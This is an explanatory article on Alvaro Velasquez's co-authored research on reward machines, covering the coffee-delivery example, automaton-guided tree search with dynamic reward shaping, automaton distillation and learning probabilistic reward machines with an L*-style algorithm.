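# Alvaro Velasquez's research on reward machines and automaton-guided reinforcement learning

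## What is a reward machine, and what have Velasquez and co-authors used it for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. A reward machine is one such rule, written as a small finite automaton that tracks how far a task has progressed and outputs a reward at each step. Alvaro Velasquez, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, has worked with several teams on algorithms that use automata of this kind, either to help an agent learn a task or to recover an objective that the agent cannot see.

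### Why a reward can depend on history

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

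Q-learning, a standard algorithm, relies on this assumption. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the table gives it an optimal policy in the limit. But the table has only one row per state, so it can't record what happened earlier.

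Even a simple task can cause problems, such as fetching coffee and taking it to the office without breaking anything. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use this task in *Reward Machines*, on a grid that represents an office building. The agent moves one square at a time in the four compass directions. It picks up coffee on a coffee square, delivers it on the office square, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for everything else.

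Suppose the state records only the agent's position, and the agent steps into the office from the square beside it. That step earns 1 if the agent collected coffee earlier and 0 if it did not. No function of the current state and action can return both values, so the reward is non-Markovian. Camacho and colleagues (2019) give a household example in *LTL and Beyond*, where closing the freezer door deserves a reward only because it follows opening the freezer and taking something out.

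Camacho and colleagues, adapting a definition from the 1990s, call an environment with such rewards a non-Markovian reward decision process. Its reward function takes the whole history of states and actions as input, and optimal behavior may depend on that history too. A learner cannot keep a table row for every possible history, because histories can be arbitrarily long. In the coffee task, a programmer could solve this by adding a "has coffee" flag to the state by hand. Automata provide a general way to work out which flags a task needs.

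### Labels, automata and temporal logic

An automaton reads atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the environment, rather than raw states such as grid coordinates or camera pixels. The coffee task needs the propositions coffee, office and decoration. A labelling function L gives the set of propositions that are true at each step, which is called that step's label. Most squares in the grid have the empty label. Somebody has to choose the propositions and build the labelling function, and on a physical robot that means building detectors.

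A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a finite set of nodes with a starting node, a set of accepting nodes, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next node for each node and label. It reads a sequence of labels one by one and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting node. In *Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shukla, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) use a task in which the agent must collect a tree and a rock in either order. Its DFA has four nodes, for nothing collected, tree only, rock only, and both, and only the last is accepting. The DFA does not record anything else about the past, such as the agent's route or the time it took.

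Drawing automata by hand becomes tedious for larger tasks, so people often write the objective as a logical formula and let software translate it. The usual language in this work is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Velasquez and Melcer (2020), in *Verification-Guided Tree Search*, define them as follows:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next time step.
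- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some point in the future.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds at all future time steps.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some future step, and φ holds until then.

The tree-and-rock task is F(tree) ∧ F(rock). The coffee task can be written G(¬decoration) ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office), which means that the agent never reaches a decoration and at some point reaches the coffee, followed at some point by the office. Nesting one F inside the other fixes the order. One of Camacho and colleagues' example instructions is to stay in the shed until daylight if it is night. If this is written as G(night → (shed U daylight)), the formula fails on any sequence that ends before dawn, even if the agent never left the shed, because U ("until") requires daylight to arrive.

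Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA. The reverse is not true, but LTLf can express a wide range of instructions about order, avoidance and repetition.

### The coffee task as a reward machine

A DFA returns one verdict on a whole sequence. A reward machine returns a number at every transition. In its simple form it has a finite set of nodes, a starting node, possibly some terminal nodes that end the episode, a transition function, and an output function that gives a reward for each node and label. (Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general version, which outputs a whole reward function over states and actions where the simple one outputs a number.)

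The machine for the coffee task has two working nodes, u₀ and u₁, and an end node. It starts in u₀, which means "no coffee yet", and stays there while the agent crosses empty squares or visits the office without coffee. If the agent steps on a decoration, the machine moves to the end node. If the agent reaches coffee, the machine moves to u₁. It outputs 0 in all three cases.

Node u₁ represents "carrying coffee". The machine stays there, outputting 0 at each step, until the agent reaches the office or a decoration. Either one moves the machine to the terminal node, with reward 1 for the office and 0 for a decoration. The office transition is the only one in the machine with a nonzero reward.

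The table below follows two label sequences through the machine, one successful and one failed.

| Step | Label, successful run | Node afterwards | Reward | Label, failed run | Node afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | u₀ | 0 | none | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | none | u₀ | 0 | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | coffee | u₁ | 0 | none | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | none | u₁ | 0 | decoration | end | 0 |
| 5 | office | end | 1 | | | |

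In the successful run, the agent enters the office twice, at steps 1 and 5. The label is the same both times, but the first visit earns a reward of 0 because the machine is in u₀, and the second earns 1 because the machine is in u₁.

Any DFA objective can become a reward machine by giving a reward of 1 on the transition that first enters an accepting node, ending the episode there, and giving 0 on all other transitions. Velasquez and co-authors use this reward when they start from a DFA. It is faithful to the objective, but an agent that explores at random may go a very long time without receiving a 1.

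### Making the reward Markovian again

The product construction combines the environment and the reward machine. The agent works with the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine's current node. When the agent takes action a and lands in s′, the machine reads the label L(s, a, s′) and moves to u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Because the machine is deterministic, the new pair (s′, u′) has probability p(s′ | s, a), and any pair with a different node has probability 0.

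The reward depends on the history only through u, which is now part of the state, so the enlarged process is an ordinary MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected return in this MDP as in the original task with its reward machine, so solving it also solves the original task. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as supplying just enough memory to make the reward Markovian.

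Q-learning then runs unchanged, with Q((s, u), a) in place of Q(s, a). For example, suppose γ = 0.9, moves always succeed, and the agent is on the square beside the office. In node u₁, the best action is to step into the office, and its value is 1. In node u₀, the best action is the first move towards the coffee. If the shortest safe trip to the coffee and back to the office takes 20 moves, the value of that action is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. The agent can learn different behavior for the same square because the table has a separate row for each node.

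The drawback is a larger table. The coffee machine roughly doubles its size, and a machine with fifty nodes would multiply it by about fifty. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, one node is enough for any Markovian reward, and more nodes can capture any reward that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition). A finite machine cannot capture a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as the exact number of times the agent has visited a square. It can capture "bring home three tools" because it needs to count only to three.

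### Where the idea comes from

Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced reward machines in 2018, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Velasquez was not an author. The paper starts from the idea that most reward functions are programs somebody wrote, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent and show it only the resulting rewards.

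The same paper presented Q-learning for reward machines, an algorithm that uses the visible structure to learn behavior for all the machine's nodes from each move in the environment. When the agent enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but it can work out from the machine that the same step from u₁ would have earned 1, and learn from that too. An agent that sees only the reward numbers, even one running on the product, has to carry coffee to the office to discover that reward.

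Camacho and colleagues then proposed reward machines as a common format for rewards. Users could write objectives in LTL, regular expressions or other formal languages, translate them automatically into reward machines, and apply the same learning algorithms to all of them. Most of the papers Velasquez has co-authored on reward machines build on this work.

### Velasquez's posts and the main papers

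Velasquez received a doctorate from the University of Central Florida in 2018 and joined the Air Force Research Laboratory the same year, according to Velasquez's *Curriculum Vitae*. The automaton papers of 2020 to 2022 list the laboratory as Velasquez's affiliation. In August 2022 Velasquez became an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Boulder and a program manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The 2023 paper lists the Boulder affiliation.

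DARPA's own pages confirm the second role. *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022) introduces Velasquez as a new program manager interested in formal language theory and machine learning for sequential decisions. *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names Velasquez as manager of a program on trustworthy systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning, and DARPA (2023) names Velasquez as manager of another on moving autonomous systems from simulation to the real world. The University of Colorado Boulder's page *Alvaro Velasquez* confirms the professorship and still lists the DARPA job, but according to the CV that job ended in August 2025. Since then Velasquez has also been chief executive of Neurosymbolic Intelligence.

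Velasquez's automaton papers, all co-written, are a small part of more than 100 publications. In 2020, Velasquez and Melcer asked whether a record of which automaton transitions tend to lead to success could help a tree search, a method that plans by simulating possible futures, when rewards are rare. In *Dynamic Automaton-Guided Reward Shaping for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues developed this idea into artificial rewards that change as the agent gains experience, and asked whether what the agent learns about an objective carries over to a new environment. In *Multi-Agent Tree Search with Dynamic Reward Shaping* (2022), Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues asked whether the method extends to teams of agents that cooperate and compete. In 2023, Shukla and colleagues asked whether an automaton can generate a curriculum, a series of easier tasks that prepares the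 agent for the full one.

Velasquez and a team from the Air Force laboratory and the universities of Colorado and Central Florida also studied how an agent can learn a reward machine when the rewards are random as well as history-dependent. Velasquez is first author of the 2021 version, *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*. The published version (2022) is titled *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, with Dohmen and Topper as the first two authors.

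### Objectives given and objectives hidden

These papers fall into two groups, according to what the agent knows at the start.

In the tree-search and curriculum papers, the agent receives the objective as a DFA, or as a formula that software turns into one. It always knows which node it is in and which labels would take it forward, but it doesn't know how best to act in the environment to make those labels occur. Shukla and colleagues recommend the approach for cases where people can state the task in advance but lack the usable model of the environment's low-level dynamics that a conventional planner needs. Tree search also requires the agent to be able to simulate its moves before making them.

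In the work on probabilistic reward machines, the agent isn't told the objective and has to reconstruct the reward machine from the labels and rewards it sees. In the coffee task, it would notice that entering the office sometimes earns a reward, but only after it has picked up coffee. It could then infer that the machine has at least two nodes, with coffee leading from one to the other. Random rewards make this harder, since a delivery that earns no reward might mean a different node or only bad luck.

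The 2022 paper on multi-agent search points out that an agent given only a reward signal could also first learn an automaton from it and then use that automaton to guide its search. Whether a person wrote the automaton or an algorithm learned it, the agent depends on the labelling function. If no proposition records that the agent has picked up coffee, an automaton that reads only labels cannot distinguish delivering the coffee from arriving without it.

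## How can an automaton guide search when rewards are rare?

In their tree-search papers, Velasquez and his co-authors study tasks whose only reward is a 1 for finishing. The search keeps a success rate for each transition in the automaton and uses these rates to guide the agent's planning.

### Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network

In Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the agent simulates many possible continuations before each real move and stores them in a tree, with the current state at the root. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combined this search with a neural network that evaluates positions. In their 2022 paper, Velasquez and colleagues use a search of the same kind, with four phases:

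1. Selection. Starting at the root, the agent repeatedly picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. Q is the average value found so far after that action, and U is a bonus for exploring.
2. Expansion. The agent adds the new state to the tree. The network estimates its value V, roughly the chance of success from there, and gives a probability π(a | s) for each action.
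3. Update. For every action on the path from the root, the agent adds 1 to the visit count N(s, a) and adds V to a running total W(s, a). Q(s, a) is W(s, a) / N(s, a).
4. Play. After a set number of rounds, the agent makes a real move, choosing each action with a probability proportional to its visits at the root. It then builds a new tree from the new state.

The exploration bonus is U(s, a) = π(a | s) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)), where the sum runs over all actions b in state s. It is large for actions that have a high probability under the network's policy but have rarely been tried in the search, and it shrinks as an action is tried more often.

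When an episode ends, the agent trains the network on the moves it actually made. The target value is 1 for every move in a successful episode and 0 for every move in a failed one. If nearly all episodes fail, nearly all targets are 0, and the network learns to predict a value close to 0 everywhere. Q is then about the same for every action, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

### A success rate for each transition

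In 2020, Velasquez and Melcer proposed collecting statistics on the automaton as well as on the environment. For each transition from node u to node u′, the agent counts how often the transition has occurred in real play, N_A, and how many of those occurrences were part of a successful episode, W_A. The transition value is the ratio:

Q_A(u, u′) = W_A(u, u′) / N_A(u, u′)

Suppose the agent in the coffee task has picked up coffee in 40 episodes and delivered it in 10 of them. The transition from "no coffee" to "carrying coffee" then has a value of 0.25. Stepping on a decoration has a value of 0. Delivering the coffee has a value of 1 once the agent has done it for the first time, because that transition always completes the task.

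Velasquez and Melcer use the automaton because it is small. One automaton transition corresponds to many transitions in the search tree, so a single successful delivery raises the value of picking up coffee from any direction and at any point in the episode. The network, by contrast, has to learn this by generalizing from the squares the agent crossed.

The search uses these values in the selection phase, where the agent now picks the action that maximizes

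Q(s, a) + U(s, a) + R_A(s, a, u)

R_A is the best transition value in the part of the tree below action a. The 2020 version simply takes the maximum. The 2022 version also allows for moves that may fail:

R_A(s, a, u) = max { Σ p(s′ | s, a) Q_A(u, u′), max p(s′ | s, a) R_A(s′, a′, u′) }

The sum gives the expected value of the immediate transition. The other term covers transitions further down the tree. It takes the best next state s′ and action a′ and weights the result by the probability of reaching s′.

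Velasquez and colleagues illustrate this with an agent choosing between two actions, a₁ and a₂. Each triggers a transition worth 0.05, but the tree already contains some later moves. Taking a₁ twice triggers a transition worth 0.1 on the second move, while nothing after a₂ is worth more than 0.05. R_A is therefore 0.1 for a₁ and 0.05 for a₂, so the agent selects a₁ if Q and U are equal for both actions. The example assumes that moves always succeed. If each move succeeded only 90% of the time and failed moves led to nothing of value, R_A for a₁ would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081.

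Velasquez and Melcer tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid modelled on Minecraft. The agent had to collect wood, make tools at a factory and return home with three of them. It could carry only two pieces of wood at a time, so it had to alternate between the wood and the factory. It earned a reward only if it finished the task within the episode's limit of 100 moves. Across 100 random layouts, the search with transition values had a larger share of its moves in successful episodes than plain MCTS did.

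In 2021, Velasquez and colleagues called this approach dynamic reward shaping and showed that it can also help an agent learn in a new environment when the objective stays the same.

### Static and dynamic shaping

Reward shaping gives an agent artificial rewards to guide it towards a rare real one. Shaping is static if these rewards stay the same throughout learning, and dynamic if they change with the agent's experience. A common static rule for automata gives the agent more reward the closer its current node is to an accepting one, measured in transitions. In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2017) used automaton-based static shaping with PROST, an existing planner based on tree search, and found that it produced better solutions.

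The 2022 paper uses a small automaton to show a limitation of such a rule. From the starting node, the agent can reach the accepting node by seeing a twice or by seeing b twice. Both routes take two transitions, so a static rule based on distance rates them equally. But suppose that a second a is easy to find in the environment and a second b is almost impossible to find. Episodes that begin with b will usually fail, the value of the b-transition will fall, and the search will shift towards a. The static rule will still rate the routes equally because it depends only on the automaton.

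### The multi-agent experiments

The 2022 paper extends the search to several agents that take turns. Each level of the tree belongs to one agent, and members of a team share an automaton and a network. Velasquez and colleagues tested it in two grid games:

- In infiltrators and guards, two infiltrators must get a key and open one of two treasure chests. Two guards must find both infiltrators and keep watch on the treasure.
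- In gladiators and goliath, two gladiators must each pick up a weapon and both have the goliath in view at the same moment. The goliath must keep each gladiator in view for three turns in a row.

The automata were still small. The gladiators' had 8 nodes and the goliath's had 16.

Teams with shaping first trained against each other for one million moves, as did teams without it. The researchers then swapped the opponents and trained the teams for another million moves. They ran the experiment twice, once with moves that always succeeded and once with moves that sent the agent sideways 10% of the time. The table shows how much more reward each team earned with shaping than without it.

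| Team | Moves always succeed | Moves sometimes slip |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltrators | 69% | 72% |
| Guards | 62% | 154% |
| Gladiators | 64% | 41% |
| Goliath | 13% | 24% |

Shaping also shortened episodes in the games between teams of the same kind. When moves always succeeded, the average length fell by 80% for infiltrators and guards and by 16% for gladiators and goliath. When moves could slip, it fell by 43% and 35%, respectively.

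The agents sometimes learned to divide the work. In one episode, both infiltrators set off towards the keys, but one turned back and headed for a chest while the other collected a key. The team won after 33 moves, counting those of all four agents.

The gains are large, but the comparison only weakly supports the paper's argument. The baseline was the same search with R_A set to 0, so it had no shaping. The experiments show that dynamic shaping beats no shaping in these two games, but comparing it with static shaping would have required a third set of teams using, for example, distance to the accepting node.

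### Where the transition values fall short

The counts start at zero, so R_A is 0 for every action and the automaton has no effect on the search until a team has won once. The agent must find that first win without the automaton's help, which is the hardest part of a task with rare rewards. A static rule can help from the first episode, because it can reward the agent for picking up coffee before anyone has delivered any.

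The values also help only when the search tree is deep enough to include an automaton transition. If the nearest coffee is twelve moves away and the tree is six moves deep, no branch contains the coffee transition, so R_A cannot guide the search.

Another weakness is that W_A / N_A records which transitions occurred in successful episodes, not which ones caused the success. In the two-branch automaton, if the branches are equally easy but the agent mostly tried b early on, when it played badly, and mostly tried a later, when the network had improved, a will have the higher success rate. The search will then favor a, so the agent will collect less of the evidence that could correct the mistake. Because the counts never expire, the early failures will continue to lower b's success rate.

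### Does shaping change what the agent learns to do?

Artificial rewards can also mislead an agent into pursuing them at the expense of the real objective. The standard safeguard is potential-based shaping, introduced by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, which Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, apply to tree search. The designer chooses a potential function Φ that gives every state a number, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

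F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted sum of these extra rewards depends only on the potentials of the first and last states, because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

A designer can derive Φ from the automaton alone, but this gives limited guidance. *PlatoLTL* (2026) calculates the extra reward for a potential based on the number of transitions left. A step that advances the automaton gets none, while a step that stays in the same node gets an amount that depends only on that node. An agent looking for coffee therefore gets the same extra reward whether it walks towards the coffee or away from it.

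Velasquez and colleagues do not use a potential function. They point out that their method leaves the environment's reward unchanged and adds artificial reward only during the lookahead. This protects the network's value targets, which still reflect real successes and failures. But the agent chooses its real moves by visit counts, and R_A affects which branches are visited. Unlike the exploration bonus, R_A does not shrink as visits accumulate. Suppose one action has Q = 0.6 and R_A = 0.1, and another has Q = 0.5 and R_A = 0.3. Once the exploration bonus has faded, the search favors the second, even though its estimated chance of success is lower. They include a constant that can reduce the influence of R_A, but they do not prove that the method preserves the best policy.

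Boeckx and Neyt's results also suggest that shaping the search doesn't always help. They trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Othello, using a hand-written potential that combined seven features, such as control of the corners. Shaping only the search made training slightly slower than using no shaping. Shaping the search and adding a network output to predict the potential did consistently better than the baseline, though the lead shrank as the number of simulations grew. Their potential was fixed and wasn't based on an automaton, so the results don't carry over directly to transition values.

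### Carrying the values to a new environment

An agent that has not yet earned a reward can start with values learned elsewhere. An automaton makes this easier because two environments can share the same objective even if they differ in size and layout. *Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Nwaorgu et al., 2023), which Velasquez co-authored, uses the shared objective to pass knowledge from a "teacher" agent to a "student".

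The teacher learns first, in a simpler environment, using a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The researchers then group the teacher's stored experiences by automaton transition and average its Q-values within each group, which gives one number, Q_teacher, for each node u and label σ. Unlike the success rate in the tree-search papers, Q-values are discounted, so a transition far from the goal gets a lower value than one close to it.

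The student trains its own network towards a target that mixes the teacher's number with the usual Q-learning target:

target = β Q_teacher(u, σ) + (1 − β) [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The weight β is 0.999ⁿ, where n is how many times the student has sampled that transition in training. It starts at 1, falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 samples and drops below 0.01 after 5,000, so the student gradually shifts from relying on the teacher to relying on its own experience.

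Because the teacher's influence fades, Singireddy and colleagues can prove that the student's Q-values converge to the optimal ones in the tabular case, a result the tree-search papers do not prove. The proof requires β to go to 0 and the usual conditions for Q-learning to hold: finitely many states and actions, rewards with bounded variance, and learning rates α that add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The sum of α(1 − β) must also be infinite, so that the student keeps learning from its own experience. Under these conditions, a bad teacher can slow the student's learning but cannot change the values it converges to. The proof does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

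For those experiments, the team trained teachers on random 7-by-7 grids and students on separately generated 10-by-10 grids. They compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning on the product of environment and automaton, and an earlier reward-machine method by Toro Icarte and colleagues. They also tested a static version of distillation, which has no teacher and calculates the values by treating the automaton as the whole environment. Both versions of distillation reduced training time and outperformed the earlier method.

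The static version can misjudge how long a route takes, as it does in a task called Diamond Mine. The agent must collect either ten pieces of gold, or wood and then a diamond, before going home. The diamond route takes three automaton transitions and the gold route eleven, so the static calculation favors the diamond. But the agent needs 30 pieces of iron to make a pickaxe before it can collect the diamond, and the automaton has no proposition for iron. The Q-values of a teacher that has played the game reflect the time spent collecting it.

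Diamond Mine comes closer to testing dynamic values against static ones than anything in the 2022 paper, but the researchers designed it as a case where the automaton misrepresents the difficulty. They also note that the teacher's values help when the best routes through the automaton are similar in both environments. If iron were plentiful in the student's world, the teacher's preference for gold would initially mislead the student. Rewards were also not rare in these tests, since agents earned 100 points for finishing and smaller rewards along the way, such as a point for each piece of gold.

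Later work supports the idea that the averaged values track progress. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) scored 200 partial attempts at a task called Dungeon Quest by adding up the values of their transitions. They then let the agent continue 50 times from where each attempt stopped. The agent succeeded 94% of the time from the higher-scoring half of the attempts and 73% from the lower-scoring half. However, Dungeon Quest's subgoals have a largely fixed order, so counting the completed ones might have predicted success about as well.

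The teacher's values still don't help the student choose between moves that leave the automaton in the same node. In *CADENT*, Alinejad, Wang and Atia (2026) try to fill this gap by also passing on the teacher's action preferences, and by reducing the teacher's weight for each state and action as the student's own estimates settle. They report 40% to 60% better sample efficiency than baselines that included automaton distillation. In a task where an underpowered rover collects parts on a mountainside, their agent reached the shortest route by about episode 400, while automaton distillation needed more than 700 episodes. But the action preferences depend on the automaton's node and not on the agent's position, so in a grid they give only a general tendency such as "go north while looking for the key".

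## How can an agent learn a hidden objective whose rewards are random?

Dohmen and colleagues study an agent that has to work out its objective from labels and random rewards, unlike the agents in the tree-search and distillation papers. An ordinary reward machine cannot represent such an objective, because it always outputs the same rewards for the same labels. They therefore define a probabilistic reward machine (PRM) and give an algorithm for learning one.

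### The probabilistic reward machine

A probabilistic reward machine (PRM) is a reward machine with random transitions. On label ℓ, it moves from node y to node y′ with probability τ(y, ℓ, y′) and outputs the reward ϱ(y, ℓ, y′), which comes from a finite set. If every probability is 0 or 1, the PRM is an ordinary reward machine.

The paper's example is a variant of the coffee task in which the coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time and makes weak coffee, which the office rejects. When the agent picks up coffee, the PRM moves to a "good coffee" node with probability 0.9 and to a "weak coffee" node with probability 0.1. The reward is 0 either way. Delivering the coffee then earns 1 from the "good coffee" node and 0 from the "weak coffee" node. The PRM also has a starting node and two end nodes, for a total of five.

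The probability of a path through the machine is the product of its transition probabilities, and the probability of a reward sequence is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that output it. For the labels "coffee, office", the rewards 0, 1 have probability 0.9 and the rewards 0, 0 have probability 0.1.

An agent carrying coffee can't tell which of the two coffee nodes the machine is in, because it has seen the same label and reward in both cases. The machine the algorithm learned avoids this by moving the chance event from pickup to delivery. Picking up coffee always leads to a single "carrying coffee" node, and entering the office from there earns a reward of 1 with an estimated probability of 0.91 and 0 otherwise. This machine has four nodes and, apart from the small error in the estimate, gives every reward sequence the same probability as the original machine does.

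The algorithm produces only reward-deterministic machines, in which transitions from the same node on the same label have different rewards if they lead to different nodes. An agent that sees the labels and rewards therefore always knows the current node.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

The algorithm adapts L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 as a way to learn a hidden DFA from a teacher who knows it. The learner can ask whether the DFA accepts a particular sequence, which is called a membership query. It can also propose a complete DFA, which is called an equivalence query. The teacher then either confirms the proposal or gives a counterexample, a sequence that one DFA accepts and the other rejects.

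L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row is a history, each column is a possible continuation, and the cell records whether the DFA accepts the history followed by the continuation. Histories with identical rows go to the same node. Before L* proposes a DFA, its table must have two properties:

- It is closed if adding one label to any history gives a row that matches an existing one, so that every transition has somewhere to go.
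- It is consistent if histories with identical rows still have identical rows after the same next label, so that every transition has only one destination.

Suppose the hidden DFA accepts any sequence in which "office" comes at some point after "coffee", and these are the only labels. L* starts with the empty history. The DFA rejects the empty sequence, "coffee" and "office", so L* proposes a one-node DFA that rejects everything. The teacher replies with the counterexample "coffee, office", and L* adds it and its first part, "coffee", as rows. The empty history and "coffee" both have the entry "reject", but adding "office" to them gives "reject" in one case and "accept" in the other. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds "office" as a column:

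| History | Followed by nothing | Followed by office |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | reject | reject |
| Coffee | reject | accept |
| Coffee, office | accept | accept |

The three rows are now different, so the next proposal has three nodes, and the teacher confirms it.

### Replacing the teacher

An agent in an unknown environment has no such teacher. It must produce a label sequence itself to see what reward follows, and it may need many attempts because the rewards are random. Dohmen and colleagues build on *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019), which adapted L\* to systems with random outputs. The histories in the table now include rewards as well as labels, and each cell counts how often each reward followed.

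To answer a membership query, the algorithm creates a temporary reward machine that rewards the agent for producing the queried labels in order. If the query is "coffee, office", the machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches coffee and another 1 when it then reaches the office. Other labels earn nothing and leave the machine in the same node. The agent runs Q-learning on the product of the environment and this machine while recording the real rewards. Every run adds to the counts, including runs that did not produce the queried sequence.

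The agent can choose actions to reach a particular label, but it can't control which reward it then receives. To find out what follows a rejected delivery, for example, it has to keep delivering coffee until one is rejected, which happens about one time in ten.

For an equivalence query, the algorithm builds a PRM from the table, and the agent uses it while learning to earn real rewards. Transitions with too few samples lead to a special sink node. A run is a counterexample if it has probability 0 under this PRM or reaches the sink. The algorithm stops if a set number of runs produces no counterexample.

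This check can find a missing outcome but not a wrong probability. If the PRM gives delivery a 60% chance of success when the true figure is 90%, no single run contradicts it, so the agent can correct the estimate only by counting outcomes over many runs. Tappler and colleagues' equivalence check also compares the observed frequencies with the model's predictions.

### Deciding whether two histories differ

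Two histories that lead to the same node should have the same reward probabilities afterwards, but their observed frequencies will differ by chance. The algorithm therefore treats them as different only if the gap is large. Suppose the agent has N samples after one history and N′ after the other, and a certain reward followed in fractions f and f′ of them. The histories count as different if, for at least one reward,

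|f − f′| > √(½ ln(2/C)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′)

The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. C sets the confidence level, and Dohmen and colleagues suggest setting C to 1/M³, where M is the total number of samples so far.

With 100 samples for each history and M = 1,000, this test requires a gap of more than about 0.65. It can then distinguish a delivery that succeeds 90% of the time from an office visit that never gives a reward, but not a coffee machine that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 20% of the time. With 10,000 samples for each history and M = 20,000, the threshold falls to about 0.08, and the agent can usually tell the two coffee machines apart.

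Tappler and colleagues use the same threshold but also count two histories as different if, once both have enough samples, some output has followed only one of them. With 100 samples of each, their test could therefore distinguish a delivery that succeeds half the time from a visit that is never rewarded, while the PRM test would usually merge them.

The definition in the March 2022 preprint of the PRM paper appears to contain a misprint. It treats two histories as different if both have data "or" if the gap exceeds the threshold. Read literally, this would make any two histories with data different, so the algorithm could never merge them. Tappler and colleagues join the conditions with "and", which also fits the preprint's later remark that the test distinguishes only histories with data.

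Two histories can each pass the compatibility test with a third but fail it with each other. With a threshold of 0.08, for example, a history with a success rate of 0.86 is compatible with histories at 0.80 and 0.92, but those two are not compatible with each other. The algorithm resolves this by assigning each history to the compatible one with the most data.

### What the three theorems establish

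The first theorem extends the product construction to PRMs. The move from (s, y) to (s′, y′) under action a has probability p(s′ | s, a) · τ(y, L(s, a, s′), y′). Dohmen and colleagues prove that the resulting MDP gives labels and rewards the same probabilities as the original task, so Q-learning can run on it. Their proof assumes a reward-deterministic PRM. Without that assumption, a policy for the product could treat good and weak coffee differently, even though a real agent could not tell them apart.

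The second theorem proves convergence when each episode lasts at least k² + 1 steps, where k is the number of nodes in the true PRM. The five-node coffee machine therefore needs episodes of at least 26 steps. If the environment can produce every label sequence, the learned machine converges with probability 1 to the true PRM or an equivalent one. If some sequences are impossible, only the learned machine's product with the environment converges, but this is enough to find the best policy.

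The proof uses a convergence result by Tappler and colleagues for random exploration. To make that result apply, Dohmen and colleagues start each query with a very low learning rate, so that the agent acts almost at random for a long time. The guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no number of episodes after which the machine is likely to be correct.

Tappler and colleagues' result also requires the counterpart of reward-determinism, and some PRMs have no finite reward-deterministic equivalent. Suppose good coffee goes cold with probability 0.1 at every step, and the office rejects cold coffee. An ordinary PRM needs one node for hot coffee and one for cold. But the chance of a successful delivery after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which differs for every n, so a reward-deterministic machine would need infinitely many nodes. The theorem's wording does not exclude this case, but the algorithm could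 never converge to a finite machine that is exactly correct.

By the third theorem, a task with m environment states and a reward-deterministic PRM of n nodes can also be represented by an environment with mn states and a deterministic reward machine with O(2ⁿ) nodes. The larger environment handles the chance events, and each node of the deterministic machine stands for a set of PRM nodes.

The paper's introduction describes this exponential increase as necessary, but the proof only constructs a machine of that size, without showing that a smaller one is impossible. The construction also keeps the original labels, which cannot work for the coffee task because a deterministic machine that reads "coffee, office" must output the same reward every time, whereas the task's reward is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. The labels would have to reveal the outcome, and then a single node is enough, because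 the enlarged environment already tracks the PRM's node and a label can specify the reward. PRMs may still be more convenient, since they don't require changes to the environment or its labels, but the theorem does not establish an exponential advantage.

### How well the algorithm works in practice

Dohmen and colleagues tested a Python version on the coffee task and other small problems. It consistently learned the PRMs in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. Its run time grew exponentially with the number of nodes in the true PRM, but only linearly with the number of transitions.

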